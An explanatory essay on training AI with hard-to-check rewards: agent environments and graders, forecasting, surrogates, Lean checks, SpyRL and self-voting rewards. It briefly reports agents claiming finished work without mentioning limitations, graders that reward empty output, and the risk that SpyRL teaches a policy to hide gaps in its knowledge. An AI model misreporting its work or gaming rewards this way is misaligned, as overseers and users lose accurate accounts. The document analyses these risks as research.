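AI has largely caught up on short tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working only from screenshots. The best agent had reached 90.2% by August on OSWorld-Verified, a set of short desktop tasks, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

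Long tasks are harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, such as filing an expense claim using evidence from several websites. In June the best model fully completed 20.6% of them. Steel.dev's tracker has since listed 32.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, although the Claude figure comes from a run with modified tasks and grading.

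Patel expected computer use to improve quickly once developers had good copies of common applications. Such copies now exist. OSWorld 2.0 runs its own versions of 31 web services, which avoids the changing layouts and bot-blocking of live sites. But the timing doesn't show that replay caused the progress, because models also became better at reading screens and using long contexts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two successive models:

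| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, partial score | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Finding items on a screen (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Retrieval from 512,000 to 1 million tokens of context | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Between the two models, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by 68% on screen-reading and 86% on long-context retrieval, but only 20% on OSWorld 2.0. Weak vision and short memory therefore probably don't explain most of the remaining failures on long tasks, although percentages from different tests aren't strictly comparable.

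Artificial Analysis tested the visual explanation more directly by giving models the same office tasks with code tools instead of the browser. The top models scored only 2 to 3 points higher, so working from screenshots hardly limits them on short tasks. But screenshots make each attempt two to three times as expensive, which makes practice less efficient in Karpathy's sense. On the long tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, agents generally clicked and typed well but forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived partway through, and skipped final checks.

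None of these comparisons isolates the effect of replay. A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same total number of attempts, giving one copy many attempts at each task and the other a single attempt at each of many more tasks.

### How many attempts reveal one good decision?

On a long task, training may have only one score with which to judge hundreds of actions. Suppose an agent filing an expense claim can either look up an employee number in an old report or rely on its notes, and looking it up raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs

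n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05²

attempts with each choice, or about 1,560. That makes 3,120 attempts in total to evaluate one decision.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. At that speed, 3,120 attempts would take 87 days one after another, but less than three hours on 1,000 identical machines. The attempts would still be expensive. The best run in *OSWorld 2.0* cost about $72 per task, so 3,120 attempts would cost roughly $226,000.

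Reinforcement learning updates the policy without checking whether differences in reward are statistically significant, so many updates push it in the wrong direction. If the model looks up the number in eight of a GRPO group's 16 attempts and doesn't in the other eight, the worse choice will have more successes about a third of the time. These errors average out over many groups, but halving a decision's advantage from 5 points to 2.5 quadruples the number of attempts needed to detect it. Decisions that recur across many tasks are easier to learn than those that matter only in one company or one election, because evidence from one task helps with the others.

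Long attempts also distort the update. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on a computer-use model, notes that failed attempts often contain more steps because they involve more trial and error. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 20 steps (reward 1) and another fails after 80 (reward 0). Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 gives +0.5 to each of the 20 steps and −0.5 to each of the 80, so the failure has four times as much weight. *UI-Mate* instead weights the average by the number of steps, which lowers it to 0.2. Each step in the successful attempt then gets +0.8 and each step in the failed one gets −0.2, so the totals of +16 and −16 balance.

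This correction doesn't identify which step mattered. To find out, the Tencent system can use a second model to compare the attempts with successful ones and give more weight to steps that made progress or introduced an error. If every attempt in the group fails, the system has no successful attempt for comparison and uses only the outcome.

### Building an office that resets

A practice environment for computer use needs files, applications, a starting state and a grader that all fit together. The Tencent researchers automated the work as follows:

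1. A language model reads an instruction, works out which files and applications it requires, and writes code to set them up. The code also varies details such as the wallpaper and window layout.
2. A generator builds the start state and a reference end state in which the task is complete.
3. A separate model writes the grader from the task description, without seeing how the generator reached the end state.
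4. The system runs the grader on both states. It must return 0 at the start and 1 at the reference end.
5. The system stress-tests the grader with a plausible but wrong end state, which must fail, and a different correct one, which must pass.
6. Real attempts expose remaining faults. The system repairs them and repeats the tests.

Suppose an agent is told to put June's total, 200, in cell C5 of a spreadsheet. Step 4 rules out a grader that rewards doing nothing, such as a raw pass rate that gives an empty patch 0.92. A grader that looks for 200 anywhere in the file would still pass step 4, but step 5 can catch it with a test that puts the total in the wrong cell. Another stress test can replace the typed number with a formula that gives 200, which a fair grader should accept.

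The grader checks the computer's final state because the agent's report is unreliable. In Artificial Analysis's office tests, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

Simulated offices differ from real ones in ways that can affect what a policy learns. The Tencent researchers found that model-written files were often shorter and more alike than real documents, and sometimes contained placeholders, which created shortcuts, so they used real files where they could. A narrow grader can also miss part of the task. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a request for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the waypoints would accept a driving route.

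The resulting 27-billion-parameter model completed 41.0% of 100 long office tasks, compared with 23.3% for the model it started from, and scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Its training combined reinforcement learning with imitation of successful attempts, so the gain doesn't measure the value of repeated practice alone.

### Training on questions that time has settled

In forecasting, whether an event happened is usually clear, but the answer may arrive weeks after the forecast. Researchers avoid the wait by training on questions whose outcomes they already know and hiding those outcomes from the model. This works because a forecast rarely affects the event, so researchers can use one recorded outcome to score any number of attempts. They can't use the record of a court case to score a different legal strategy, because it shows only what happened with the arguments the lawyers actually made.

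The usual reward for a forecast is the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is the outcome (1 or 0). *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model. In one version, unreadable answers received −1, the same as a wrong forecast made with complete certainty. In another, they received −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of that size trained with proper scoring rules matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and gave more reliable probabilities.

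Open-ended questions, such as who will win an election, require the model to give an answer as well as a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which used about 50,000 questions, found that combining the Brier score with a reward for correct answers worked better than the Brier score alone. This is probably because a right answer given with low confidence otherwise scores little more than a wrong one. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, c − (q − c)², a right answer at 10% confidence scores 0.19 and a wrong one −0.01. An extra point for being right widens that gap from 0.2 to 1.2, which encourages the model to guess on hard questions instead of answering "Unknown".

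*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to search for evidence as well as to forecast. The training set had 3,965 tasks from 1,028 events on Polymarket, a prediction market, because most events were asked about at several dates before the outcome. On 230 later events, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (lower is better) and raised its accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. Giving every option equal probability would score 0.771. Training on only one date per event gave 0.668. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the outcome, improving the score by 0.072, compared with 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days.

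But the extra dates don't create extra outcomes. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen 30% of the time. When it does fail to happen, training rewards the attempts that gave it the lowest probability at every date. Only a large number of separate events can average out this luck.

Ye and colleagues also show that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can undermine the Brier score. Suppose the true probability is 70% and the model's forecasts cluster around that figure. A small change in the forecast affects the score by 0.6 times its size if the event happens and by 1.4 times if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread of scores makes the two cases count equally, so in large groups the update aims for

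(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) ≈ 0.84

instead of 0.70. As forecasts rise, so does the target. In the experiments, the division made probabilities too extreme while leaving accuracy almost unchanged, so the researchers only subtracted the mean.

When a model trains on past events, the main danger is that the answer may leak. The model may have read about the outcome in pretraining, or its search tool may return an article written afterwards. Training would then reward it for remembering or finding the answer rather than forecasting it, and the score would look excellent. Ye and colleagues used only events dated after the model's release and limited each search to articles available on the forecast date. Their practice environment, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), also hides market prices from the model. The survey recommends testing on questions that were still open during training, which gives the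 safest evidence that a model can forecast.

Live training removes the risk of leaked outcomes, but rewards again have to wait for those outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model for eight consecutive days, rewarding its forecasts when real questions resolved. The model's predictions improved, but eight days is long enough only for questions that resolve quickly.

### When each trial takes days

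Suppose a policy designs enzymes, and a laboratory needs five days to make and test a batch. A slow test can still produce plenty of data if many trials run at once. With 96 designs on a plate, 33 plates would hold the 3,120 designs needed to detect a five-point improvement. But reinforcement learning normally needs fresh attempts after each update. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take 142 years at five days each, so the policy has to learn from a few large batches or get most of its scores from a faster substitute for the test.

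Such a substitute is called a *surrogate*. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trained a language model as a surrogate for measuring program speed. The model reads a program and predicts which of eight ranges its measured speed-up will fall into, and its reward depends on the actual measurement. One version of the reward penalises a near miss less than a distant one. Timing a program takes far less effort than testing an enzyme, but the approach is the same, and the surrogate still needs real measurements to learn from.

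In a simple model, surrogate scores and real results both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. Choosing the best of 1,000 designs by surrogate score gives a real result about 1.6 standard deviations above average, while testing ten random designs in the laboratory and keeping the best gives about 1.5. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the surrogate's advantage disappears. Training may well lower the correlation by moving the policy towards designs unlike those used to build the surrogate. A laboratory can do better by using the surrogate to choose a shortlist and then testing those designs.

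Patel suggests a more speculative substitute, in which a model builds its own simulation of a job and practises in it. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, plays dozens of imagined games for each step of a real one. Patel thinks it would probably beat a novice human if both had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game. Simulating a business or an election is much harder, and a policy could learn to exploit errors in the simulation.

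In medicine, relying on a poor surrogate can lead to deaths. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients taking either of two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those given a placebo. Rewarding written medical advice for next-day satisfaction would have a similar weakness, because a patient may be pleased with advice that later proves harmful. Waiting to see whether the patient recovers would give a better score, but a developer could not then try different advice on the same patient from the same starting point. The developer would have to compare different patients, and would need about 3,120 of them to detect a rise in the recovery rate from 50% to 55%.

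## Can a hard-to-check task be turned into an easy-to-check one?

When the real goal is slow or expensive to measure, a developer can train the policy on a different task that is easier to check and hope the skill carries over. Answer keys and test suites make checking easier by adding information to a task. The conversions below instead restate the task, change it, or use the model's own answers as the key.

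### Stating the problem in Lean

Without an answer key, the final number in a competition problem gives a checker little to go on. Formalisation combines the problem and a proposed answer into one precise statement, such as "the number of pairs meeting these conditions is 117". If someone or something finds a proof, Lean can check it in seconds. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, trained on millions of problems that software had translated in this way, according to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

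Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, used Lean to reward ordinary written solutions. Searching for proofs is expensive, so they test only one answer per group:

1. The policy writes a group of solutions, and a program picks the most common final answer.
2. Software translates the problem and that answer into Lean and searches for a proof.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0.
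4. If the search finds no proof, the most common answer gets a penalty. The other answers get rewards that depend on how common each one is among the rest.

A failed search is inconclusive, because the answer may be wrong, the translation may have failed, or the proof may be too hard to find. The policy would learn nothing if every solution got 0, so the fourth step assigns different rewards, but these can penalize a correct answer. Suppose four of eight solutions give 117, three give 120 and one gives 96. With the penalty strength set to 1, after a failed search each solution that gives 117 gets −0.25, each that gives 120 gets +0.33, and the one that gives 96 gets 0. If 117 is right, the update pushes the policy towards 120, a wrong answer.

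Even so, the method nearly matched training with true answers. For one of the three models, Gupta and Joshi report an average score across nine benchmarks of 35.40 with the method and 35.56 with true answers. Chen and colleagues also found higher pass@k with the method than with true answers.

The conversion removes the need for an answer key, but only for problems that software can translate into a formal statement and prove. Most medical advice has no such statement. Even when the conversion works, the problem can be misstated, and faulty reasoning that reaches the right number still earns a reward, as it does with an answer key.

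### Hiding a fact

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make open-ended tasks easy to check, called reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). The training environment hides a fact, copies of a model do the original task, and the copies then try to work out the fact from the results. The environment chose the fact, so it can grade their guesses exactly.

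Their example, SpyRL, follows the party game *Who Is the Spy?* One round on summarisation works as follows:

1. The environment picks a long government report and secretly makes one of five players the spy.
2. Four players, the civilians, receive the whole report. The spy's copy has one continuous stretch missing, amounting to 20% of the text.
3. Every player writes a summary.
4. Every player reads all five summaries and votes for the suspected spy.
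5. A correct vote earns 1 and a wrong vote earns 0. The summaries earn rewards that fall as they attract more votes.

Let s be the number of votes for the spy, vⱼ the number for civilian j, and v̄ the civilians' average. The rewards for the summaries are

- **Spy:** −β(s − v̄)
- **Civilian j:** β(s − v̄)/4 − λ(vⱼ − v̄)

where β and λ set the strength of each part. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one civilian gets two and the others get none. With β = λ = 1, the spy earns −2.5, the suspected civilian −0.875 and the other three +1.125 each. The trainer then subtracts a running average for each role, so that the spy's handicap doesn't count as bad writing. Training alternates between voting and writing, because updating both at once made the model worse at mathematics than it had been at the start.

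The environment can verify the votes but not the rewards for the summaries. A vote against a civilian misidentifies the spy, yet it still lowers that civilian's reward. The writers are therefore training against a judge, although the judge learns from a verifiable reward.

The trained models did better on the original task. GPT-4o compared their summaries with those of the untrained models, seeing each pair in both orders:

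| Model | ROUGE-L on government reports, before | After | Win rate on government reports | Average win rate on five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.2 | 36.7 | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0 | 34.1 | 78.2% | 75.4% |

A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gave average win rates of 79.8% and 76.1%. Ten PhD students evaluated stories instead of summaries. Across 400 prompts, they ranked the trained 4-billion-parameter model's story above the untrained model's 80% of the time on one benchmark and 85% on the other. SpyRL's stories were about as good as those from a model trained with a rubric and GPT-4o as judge, winning 48% to 49% of comparisons, and SpyRL avoided the judge's cost of roughly $900.

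In 100 games of each kind, GPT-4o gave lower rankings to the outputs that received more votes against them. For stories, this is partly by design, because the voters' instructions include a small rubric that lists shallowness, weak narrative and low creativity as grounds for suspicion.

The game can correct only faults that some players make and others don't. If all five summaries ramble or repeat the same mistake, voting can't penalise it. The spy also gets a higher reward when it hides that it is missing information, which could teach a policy to write confidently about things it hasn't read. ROUGE-L and overall preferences would not measure that habit separately. In a medical version, the environment could hide a patient's allergy from one player. A reply recommending the wrong drug would be easy to spot, but training would also favour advice vague enough to hide that the player didn't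 know about the allergy.

### Starting from a known answer

A developer can also choose the answer first and build the question from it. For example, they can differentiate x² sin x to get 2x sin x + x² cos x, then ask the policy to integrate the result. Integrating is much harder than differentiating, but a program can test a proposed answer numerically at a few points. Similarly, a developer could break one function in a working repository, ask the policy to repair it, and check the repair with tests that passed before the function was broken.

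Ordinary text also provides known answers. RPT, described by He and colleagues, hides the next token in a passage and rewards the policy for predicting it. This gives an enormous supply of questions, but many continuations may be reasonable, and only the one the author wrote earns a reward. Another method, DuPO, rewards a model when it can reconstruct the original input from its own output. This suits tasks where the output should preserve all the information in the input, but in summarisation it would favour summaries that leave nothing out.

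Questions constructed from known answers can differ from the ones people need answered. A bug inserted on purpose may be easier to fix than one that survived years of use. A case description written from a diagnosis may fit another disease equally well, and good medical advice involves more than a correct diagnosis.

He and colleagues trained models on Countdown puzzles, which suit this approach because the puzzle maker can combine some numbers first and then reveal only the numbers and the total. The model checked its own solutions during training, and the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter instruction-following версия rose from just above 60% to over 80% on new puzzles. The test used only Countdown puzzles, so it doesn't show whether the training helps with other mathematics.

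Another way to use known answers is to rewrite an open question as a multiple-choice or short-answer question. Nemotron-CrossThink, also described by He and colleagues, turns web questions about law, physics and social science into multiple-choice questions. This extends automatic checking to many subjects, but it also rewards lucky guesses and elimination. Short answers make guessing harder but still narrow the task. For example, a question about which temperature makes a baby's fever urgent has a checkable answer, but it doesn't test whether the policy would ask the baby's age.

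### Letting the model write the key

*Self-generated rewards* don't require a known answer. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), the policy answers each question 64 times and earns a reward for each answer that matches the most common one.

At the start of training on the 2024 AIME, only 37% of the keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The reason is that a wrong key still gives the correct reward, 0, to every wrong answer that differs from it. Suppose the true answer is 117 but the most common answer is 120:

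| Answer | Reward | Is the reward right? | Attempts early in training | Attempts late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 1 | No | 3 | 15 |
| 117 | 0 | No | 2 | 1 |
| Other wrong answers | 0 | Yes | 11 | 0 |

Of the 16 rewards, 11 are right early in training and none are right late in training. The AIME rewards were so accurate at first because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of attempts. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which gives a model its rewards as messages, found the same effect on the 2024 AIME, where only 16.56% of the answer keys were correct but 71.71% of the rewards were.

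The 92% figure overstates how informative the rewards are. The model's initial accuracy was 12.9%, so giving every attempt a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. The errors also occur where they do the most harm. In the early column, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, so J is −0.21, similar to its value with a wrong answer key. Any useful learning has to come from questions with correct keys, or from habits that carry over between questions.

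Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy on the AIME nevertheless rose to 40.2%. On another competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended more than 20 points more accurate than its original majority votes, so it did more than copy them. *TTRL* attributes this to the keys improving along with the model. Part of the gain may also come from the model learning to finish its answers within the 3,072-token limit. That may be most of what it learned on the easiest MATH-500 problems, where its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its responses shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

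### Why long runs collapse

He and colleagues show mathematically how voting feeds on itself. If p is the current probability of the most common answer, one round of training can raise it to at most

p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p),

where β is now the strength of the penalty for moving away from the previous round's policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% can reach 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Correctness appears nowhere in the formula. The proof that the policy ends up always giving its original favourite assumes that the favourite never changes, whereas in practice learning from one question can change the answers to others.

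Gupta and Joshi trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with the voting reward matched training with true answers. Then accuracy fell while the voting reward kept rising. They report that the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps.

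Runs with 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. The researchers suspect that a small training set changes the model's behaviour only locally. Even training on 32 problems chosen because their majority answers were wrong improved performance on other competition problems, which suggests that the model was learning general habits rather than correct answers.

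Average accuracy can hide the damage done by a voting reward. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Gupta and Joshi report from that study that models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. This can happen if the model becomes more consistent on problems it already usually solves.

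### Sharpening or learning the task

Rewarding a model for the answers it already gives most often is a form of *distribution sharpening*, which makes likely outputs more likely and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. Squaring the probabilities, a common way to sharpen, raises the ratio between them from 6:1 to 36:1. A reward for correctness can make the right answer more likely than the wrong one, as long as the model sometimes samples the right answer.

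Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two using the same training method. One reward was the response's log-probability under the original model, and the other was whether its final answer was correct. They also tried a version that scored every response over a fixed number of tokens. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

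| Reward | Stopped early | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 63.5% | 19.6% |
| Likelihood, fixed length | 63.1% | 60.0% |
| Correct answer | 66.8% | 66.9% |

The collapse came largely from length, because every extra token tends to lower a response's log-probability. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, scores −10.5, while a response of five tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, scores −3.5. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing a shorter answer, even if each token is less probable. Holding the length fixed removed most of the collapse, but rewarding likelihood still scored about 6 points lower than rewarding correctness under the same fixed-length rule.

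On harder competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model also did better when trained with the correctness reward than with any form of sharpening, and its pass@k rose above the original model's. This is evidence that a task reward adds something beyond confidence, though not that it creates skills from nothing. The length explanation applies to likelihood rewards, but voting compares only final answers and collapses for the reason in the formula above. Stopping early does not fully fix either problem, because choosing when to stop requires some questions with known answers.

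### A little outside checking

Known answers for a few well-chosen questions can also help during training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. This makes sense if the harm comes from particular questions where the majority answer is wrong, since labeling a question whose majority answer is already correct changes nothing.

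The outside check can help even when it is quite inaccurate. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. Only 25% to 39% of the answers its verifier approved were correct, according to Gupta and Joshi. Giving those answers extra weight still beat ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the answers that failed the check made results worse. Weighting lets an unreliable check change the result of a close vote without eliminating correct answers.

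### Testing a conversion

A conversion works if a higher score on the substitute leads to better results on the original task, according to a judge that had no part in training. The comparison should continue throughout a run, since majority voting looks successful early on. It should also include a training run without the feature that supposedly makes the conversion work.

Wang and colleagues ran such a control on mathematics by removing the spy. The model's MATH-500 score rose from 68.2% to 71.6% without the spy and to 79.5% with the full game, so the hidden information accounted for most of the gain. The same control on summaries would show how much of their improvement came from hiding text and how much from competition between writers.

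The substitute task also has to use the same skill as the original. GPT-4o compared each trained model's summaries of government reports with the untrained model's. It preferred the summaries from the model trained on stories 56.1% of the time, but those from the model trained on the mathematics game only 45.6% of the time.

For medical advice, physicians could compare full replies from before and after training without knowing which were which. They would need to judge safety and accuracy as well as overall preference, because a policy trained to hide gaps in its information might write more convincing but less safe replies.

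## Does ease of checking predict where AI improves?

Converting a hard-to-check task into one that is easier to check is worthwhile only if easy checking speeds up progress. Wei's law implies that it does. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei predicted a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others. Wei also expected AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. Progress in 2026 partly tests both predictions.

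### Mathematics in 2026

The best evidence for the law comes from mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model that solve or substantially advance open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all came from one agent given one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). On average, each result took about as much compute as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, as the Xena Project reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

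On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

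These successes fit the law, but easy checking can't explain which problems the model solved. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Lean could also check a formal proof of any of the others. The difference was presumably how hard a proof was to find, which the law covers only by requiring that a task be solvable.

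A research proof is also much harder to check than a competition answer. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Lean would reject a proof with such an error, but more than half of the papers were released without a Lean version.

### How much did checkable rewards contribute?

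OpenAI's post doesn't describe how the company trained the model, so it's unclear how much of the model's ability came from checkable rewards. Smaller experiments show that the effect can be large. Training with only rule-based rewards raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME about fivefold. Differences in pretraining data can't explain that rise, because training started from a fixed pretrained model. But AIME problems have short answers, unlike most problems in research mathematics.

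Some of the success probably came from letting the model think for longer. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, uses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from longer thinking and from more training. Matching the gain from 100 times as much compute at the time of use typically took 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. If gains grow with the logarithm of compute, 10 times as much thinking gives the same gain as 100 times as much training. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because models also learn to use long reasoning well through reinforcement learning.

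A checker can also help after training, when the model is in use. An agent can write many proofs and keep one that Lean accepts, even if nobody rewarded it for Lean proofs in training. Checkability would then explain the result without making the model easier to train, and Wei's law is about ease of training.

AI might also improve faster on checkable tasks simply because laboratories spend more on them, even if each dollar buys no more progress there than elsewhere. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the laboratories' main bet as training on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of environments, which they can do only where they can score attempts. If higher spending explains the faster improvement, Wei's prediction of jagged progress would be right even though the claim about ease of training was wrong.

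AI assistance may also be speeding up progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But the estimated rate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the historical rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

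### Progress that nobody can score

Progress is easier to notice on tasks with scores, so the law may look stronger than it is. Suppose there are 50 checkable skills and 50 uncheckable ones, and AI improves at 30 of each. If researchers detect 95% of the improvements in checkable skills but only 20% of those in uncheckable skills, they will record an average of 28.5 and 6 improvements, respectively. About 83% of recorded progress would then be in checkable skills, even though checkability had no effect on how many skills improved.

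METR's assessment has this limitation because much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The problem may be growing, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in another METR publication, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Several sources do report that AI is weaker where checking is hard:

- Scale AI's *New Frontier of AI* contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions. Scale AI sells data and evaluations for AI training, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.
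- *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) observes that models optimised without a verifier for open-ended writing tend to produce fluent but low-quality text, or "AI slop".
- *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that such research remains challenging for frontier agents. It calls the findings tentative and discloses that its authors are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI.

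These reports mostly describe how well AI does a task now, whereas the law concerns how easily training improves AI's performance. A task that is hard to check can also be hard for other reasons, such as taking months or depending on unwritten knowledge.

To test this directly, researchers would first have people rate how easy a set of tasks is to check, without knowing how well AI does on them. They would then pair tasks that take a skilled person about the same time but differ in how easy they are to check, and have experts grade work from successive models without knowing which model produced it. They would also need to record how much training went into each kind of task. Expert grading is too slow to use as a reward in training, but comparing models may take only a few hundred grades.

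### Will hard-to-score skills keep up?

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that AI is already accelerating its own development and that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, "has so far followed the same curve". Ord, writing the same month, disagreed about what comes next, expecting skills that are hard to score to plateau at a lower level than easily scored ones.

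Anthropic's evidence covers tasks with very different kinds of score:

| Task | How Anthropic scored it | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code that trains a small model | Running time, with fixed correctness checks | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April 2026) |
| The most open-ended coding tasks | A Claude model judged whether the session succeeded | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
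| Choosing the next step after a researcher took a detour | A Claude model that knew how the session ended compared the two choices | Beat the human 51% of the time (November 2025) | Beat the human 64% of the time (April 2026) |

The largest gain is on the task with the clearest score. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up. But the units differ too much to compare rates of progress, and a rise from 26% to 76% in six months is not slow.

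An open-ended task can still be easy to check. Anthropic calls a task open-ended when the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. In its example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Finding the setting was hard, but Claude could confirm the answer by reproducing the crash and testing a fix. Success on such tasks is weak evidence of success on work where even a finished answer is hard to judge.

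The same applies to an Anthropic study in which Claude agents researched whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents were scored on the share of a known performance gap they recovered. They recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

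The next-step comparison comes closest to testing judgement, but it used only 129 moments, all selected because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. If the two results were independent samples, the 95% interval for the 13-point gain would run from about 1 to 25 points. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may have shared some preferences with the models it judged.

Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals, which it considers part of "research taste", along with deciding which results to trust. It suggests that AI may acquire taste after failing at it for a time, as it did with explaining jokes. The joke example counts against a strong reading of the law, since explaining a joke has no answer key. But Anthropic's claim about a shared curve covers only capabilities it can measure, so others could still plateau.

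Ord's paper on scaling doesn't establish a plateau for those skills either, because its evidence comes from benchmarks. It does suggest that relying on carry-over could take a lot of compute. Suppose a scored skill rises by one point for every tenfold increase in training compute, and half of each gain carries over to an unscored skill. Raising the unscored skill by one point would then take a hundredfold increase. The unscored skill would still improve, only more slowly, but a short record could easily fit either slow progress or a plateau.

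The disagreement matters less to Anthropic's wider argument than it might seem, because Anthropic thinks most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. AI could therefore speed up research considerably even if people still chose the problems. If progress depends more on choosing the right problems, a plateau in AI's judgement would limit that speedup much more.

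### OpenAI's research tasks

Results from OpenAI's own research don't fit a simple version of the law. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete delegated tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

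Serving code seems easier to check than a warning about a training run. A program can test whether the code's outputs are right and measure how quickly they arrive. The problem that a warning predicts might become clear only days later, or never if somebody intervenes. If ease of checking were the main influence, the two figures would probably be reversed.

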